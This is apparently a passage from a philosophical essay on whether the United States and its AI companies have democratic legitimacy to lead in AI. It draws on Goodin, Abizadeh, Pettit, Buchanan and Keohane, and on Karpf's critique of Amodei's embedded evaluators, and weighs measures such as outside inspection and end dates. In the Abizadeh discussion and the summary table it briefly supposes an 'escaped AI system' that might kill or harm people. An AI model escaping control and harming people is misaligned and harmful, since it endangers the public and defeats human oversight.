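But Goodin's own reasoning makes a global body for AI alone hard to defend. He justifies equal votes by arguing that people's stakes differ from issue to issue but roughly even out if the same representatives decide many issues. They may not even out on a single issue. Taiwanese people, for example, have more at stake than Uruguayans in who gets advanced chips. Giving them extra votes would require a way to measure stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

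Theorists hoped to use the all-affected principle to decide where one electorate should end and another begin. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive version is the only coherent one, but that it can't serve this purpose because it would include nearly everyone in every electorate.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, defends a narrower principle that applies to people whom a state coerces. Coercion always subjects one person to another's will, so he thinks a democrat must justify it to the people coerced, through institutions in which they can take part as free equals. Even perfectly just laws would lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat issued them. Writing about immigration, he concludes that a democracy has no right to close its borders without giving foreigners a part in the decision.

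By Abizadeh's standard, an American refusal to sell chips arguably coerces no foreigner, but a threat to punish a Taiwanese company for selling them to a Chinese customer does coerce the company's managers, so they should have a part in making the rule. A Nigerian whom an escaped AI system might kill has no such claim, because endangering people is different from coercing them. This is a serious omission, since the danger may be worse than the coercion.

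*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* objects that Abizadeh includes too many people and argues that coercion needs democratic approval only from those subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist who has to obey French law for a week does not need a vote in France. Even on this view, the Taiwanese managers have a stronger claim than the tourist. They could escape the American rules by giving up American technology, but they have no adequate substitute for it, and the rules have no end date.

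Nobody can organise a vote for all humanity, which is a practical obstacle for both principles. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the world has no political structure for such a vote and no shared public debate, and that real democracy also needs a free press and checks on officials.

Representation would be just as difficult. If governments voted, the Chinese government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who never chose it. If individuals voted, people in China would need secret ballots and free campaigns, which their government would not allow. Excluding them for that reason would deny them a say in global decisions because they lack one in their own country.

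A defender of American leadership can therefore fairly say that the ideal procedure is unavailable, but that does not give the strongest democracy the authority the procedure would have had. In the same way, a flood that prevents a parliament from meeting does not give the richest citizen the power to legislate.

### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. The slave has to watch the master's moods and stay on good terms with the master. Pettit calls it domination when someone has the power to interfere in people's choices and those people cannot control that power. Abizadeh similarly notes that slaves whose masters allow them plenty of good options still lack independence.

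Pettit's idea fits the allies' position in June well. Britain could ask for an exemption but not insist on one. Mark Carney thought nobody had acted wrongly, but if Pettit is right, that is irrelevant. Even after Fable came back, the United States could cut it off again. The lesser-evil argument gives people a good reason to prefer the kinder of two masters, but they would still be subject to that master's power.

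Critics object that on Pettit's definition almost nobody can be free. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that whatever protects people from a master depends on the rest of the population, who could always band together and become a master themselves. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think people are freer when others are less likely to interfere with them. On their view, Canadians lose little freedom to an American government that is very unlikely to use AI against them, while Taiwanese people could lose a great deal to a Chinese government.

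This is a good reply for now, but an American election can change the likelihood of interference while the power remains. Pettit also wants the people subject to a power to have enough control over it that they do not depend on goodwill, which does not require making interference impossible.

Goodin, Abizadeh and Pettit would take up the complaints of different people.

| Person | Affected (Goodin) | Coerced (Abizadeh) | Dominated (Pettit) |
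|---|---|---|---|
| A Taiwanese manager facing American penalties for selling chips to China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Canadian banker who may lose an American model | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if there is no good substitute |
| A Nigerian whom an escaped AI system might harm | Yes | No | Unclear, since the developers endanger her without seeking to control her |

### From a company to its own country

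Anyone who claims that democracies have a right to lead in AI has to bridge three gaps in authority. The narrowest is between an American company and the American public.

In his reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf grants Amodei "temporary status as the *less-bad-AI-guy*" among the heads of AI companies. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But he does not think this entitles Amodei to set the terms of regulation, because he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in the company's way. His objection applies the distinction between being better and having authority to companies instead of countries.

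Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to bank supervision. The law requires bank supervision, and the government can impose heavy fines. Without that legal force, Karpf expects the companies to capture the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, their pay will probably come from funders who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

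Amodei could answer that a company doesn't need anyone's permission to slow down or let inspectors in. The law he proposed in November would also require embedded evaluators. If Congress passed it, elected representatives would have decided what the evaluators were for, which would meet much of Karpf's objection. Until then, the companies decide how much risk the public should bear, which Congress has neither forbidden nor voted to approve.

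### From voters to foreigners

Even a perfect American law would authorise the companies only on behalf of Americans. Democratic governments are supposed to respond to their own people, not to everyone they seriously affect, and Buchanan and Keohane call this a deep flaw from the standpoint of anyone who thinks all people matter equally. Making the United States more democratic would not correct it, since a president who listened more closely to American voters might have kept Fable within the United States for longer.

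A democracy can give foreigners some protection by binding itself to a treaty that limits what it may do to them. In the United States, voters would authorise that limit through the Senate. The protection would depend on how well the treaty could be enforced, because a future president could withdraw from it.

### From the present to later generations

Whoever leads in AI might also make decisions for people not yet born. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, describes a "presentist bias" in elections, since only people alive now can vote while later generations suffer many of the consequences, as with climate change. The bias would be worse for AI if Aschenbrenner is right that whoever wins the race could shape the world for a century.

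In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that this is a problem for democracy, because he thinks nobody alive today can affect people who live several generations from now. The philosopher Derek Parfit made famous a serious argument for a similar conclusion, absurd as it sounds. Any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive are different from those who would otherwise have been born. Someone born in 2150 under a regime that arose from our choices could not complain that we had made her worse off, because without those choices she would never have existed.

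If this is right, later generations have no claim under the all-affected principle. But Abizadeh and Pettit can still object on their behalf. Whoever is alive in 2150 will be coerced or dominated if they have no control over the powers they live under, even if they would not have existed without those powers.

The lesser-evil argument is stronger for future generations than for people in other countries. Nobody can consult people who aren't born yet, so the best the living can do is leave them able to change course, and a democracy is more likely than a dictatorship to do that. But a permanent lead, such as the "eternal 1991" Amodei hopes for, would take away some of that ability, however good the leader was at the beginning.

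### Measures that could add legitimacy

Goodin points out in *Global democracy* (2010) that votes for everyone were a late step in the growth of democracy within countries. Much earlier, people had limited the ruler's arbitrary power and made the ruler answer to somebody. English barons forced King John to accept limits in 1215, more than six centuries before most working men could vote. A leading AI power could take similar early steps without waiting for a world parliament.

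| Measure | Theories it would help to satisfy | What it would leave unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Published limits | Buchanan and Keohane, on integrity | Pettit, unless outsiders can enforce them |
| Outside inspection | Buchanan and Keohane, on information; Raz, if it shows outsiders that the rules serve them | Goodin and Abizadeh |
| A voice for outsiders | Goodin and Abizadeh, if it includes votes; Pettit, if it includes a power to block | Simmons, for countries that never agreed |
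| Shared benefits | Buchanan and Keohane, on comparative benefit | Simmons, Abizadeh and Pettit |
| An end date | Simmons, if only willing countries renew; Pettit, in part | Goodin and Abizadeh, if the leader alone decides on renewal |

If the leader published limits on its conduct, other countries would know in advance what it will not do. The United States could promise, for example, never to cut off an ally's hospitals without notice or use its AI to interfere in foreign elections. Everyone could see if it broke such a promise. But Pettit's kind master can make promises too, so a limit protects outsiders much better if they can take a violation to a court or arbitrator that the leader does not control.

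Outside inspection would let other countries check whether the leader was keeping its word and whether its systems were as safe as it claimed. President Johnson set a nuclear precedent in 1967 when he offered to let the IAEA inspect American civilian nuclear sites, mainly to reassure countries without the bomb that inspections would not put them at a disadvantage. The offer took effect in 1980 but excluded anything directly important to national security. A similar exception for AI could cover most of what outsiders were worried about. Buchanan and Keohane also think inspection is not enough if only the strongest parties can act on it. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Inspectors who reported only to Washington and the AI companies would have the same flaw.

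Consultation would be a modest way to start giving outsiders a voice. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the American practice in which agencies publish a proposed rule and answer comments before adopting it. Export restrictions could go through a similar process, except in emergencies. This would have given Britain and Canada a chance to object in June, but Abizadeh would not accept it as a substitute for deciding as equals. A council in which other democracies could vote on shared safety rules would come closer to that, but people living under dictatorships would still have no voice in it. In 2021, organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change. A similar panel on AI could include some Chinese citizens without asking the Chinese government to represent them, though they might not feel free to criticise that government, and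 nobody would have to follow the panel's advice.

Shared benefits are central to Amodei's coalition, but they contribute less to legitimacy than he seems to hope. Simmons points out that we do not usually think someone gains a right to direct or coerce others by giving them benefits they did not ask for. For Pettit, benefits can even make things worse, because a country that runs its hospitals on a free American model has more to lose if it offends the United States. Benefits that remain useful after a quarrel, such as a vaccine recipe or a downloadable model, avoid this problem. But some of them create another danger, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

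An end date would make the leader's permission temporary, and the leader would have to ask others to renew it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that countries might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind international institutions. Similarly, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables in 1789 that a law should expire after 19 years, because most of the adults who had made it would be dead by then. The drawback of a fixed date for AI is that a hostile rival could wait for it. A condition, such as "until the threat has passed", avoids this problem but lets the leader decide whether the condition has been met. As a compromise, the leader's special powers could lapse on a fixed date unless a majority of the other democracies voted to extend them.

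Even then, the others would have to be willing to refuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, required a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. This was the best chance for countries without nuclear weapons to demand disarmament in return, but they settled for promises with no date for it.
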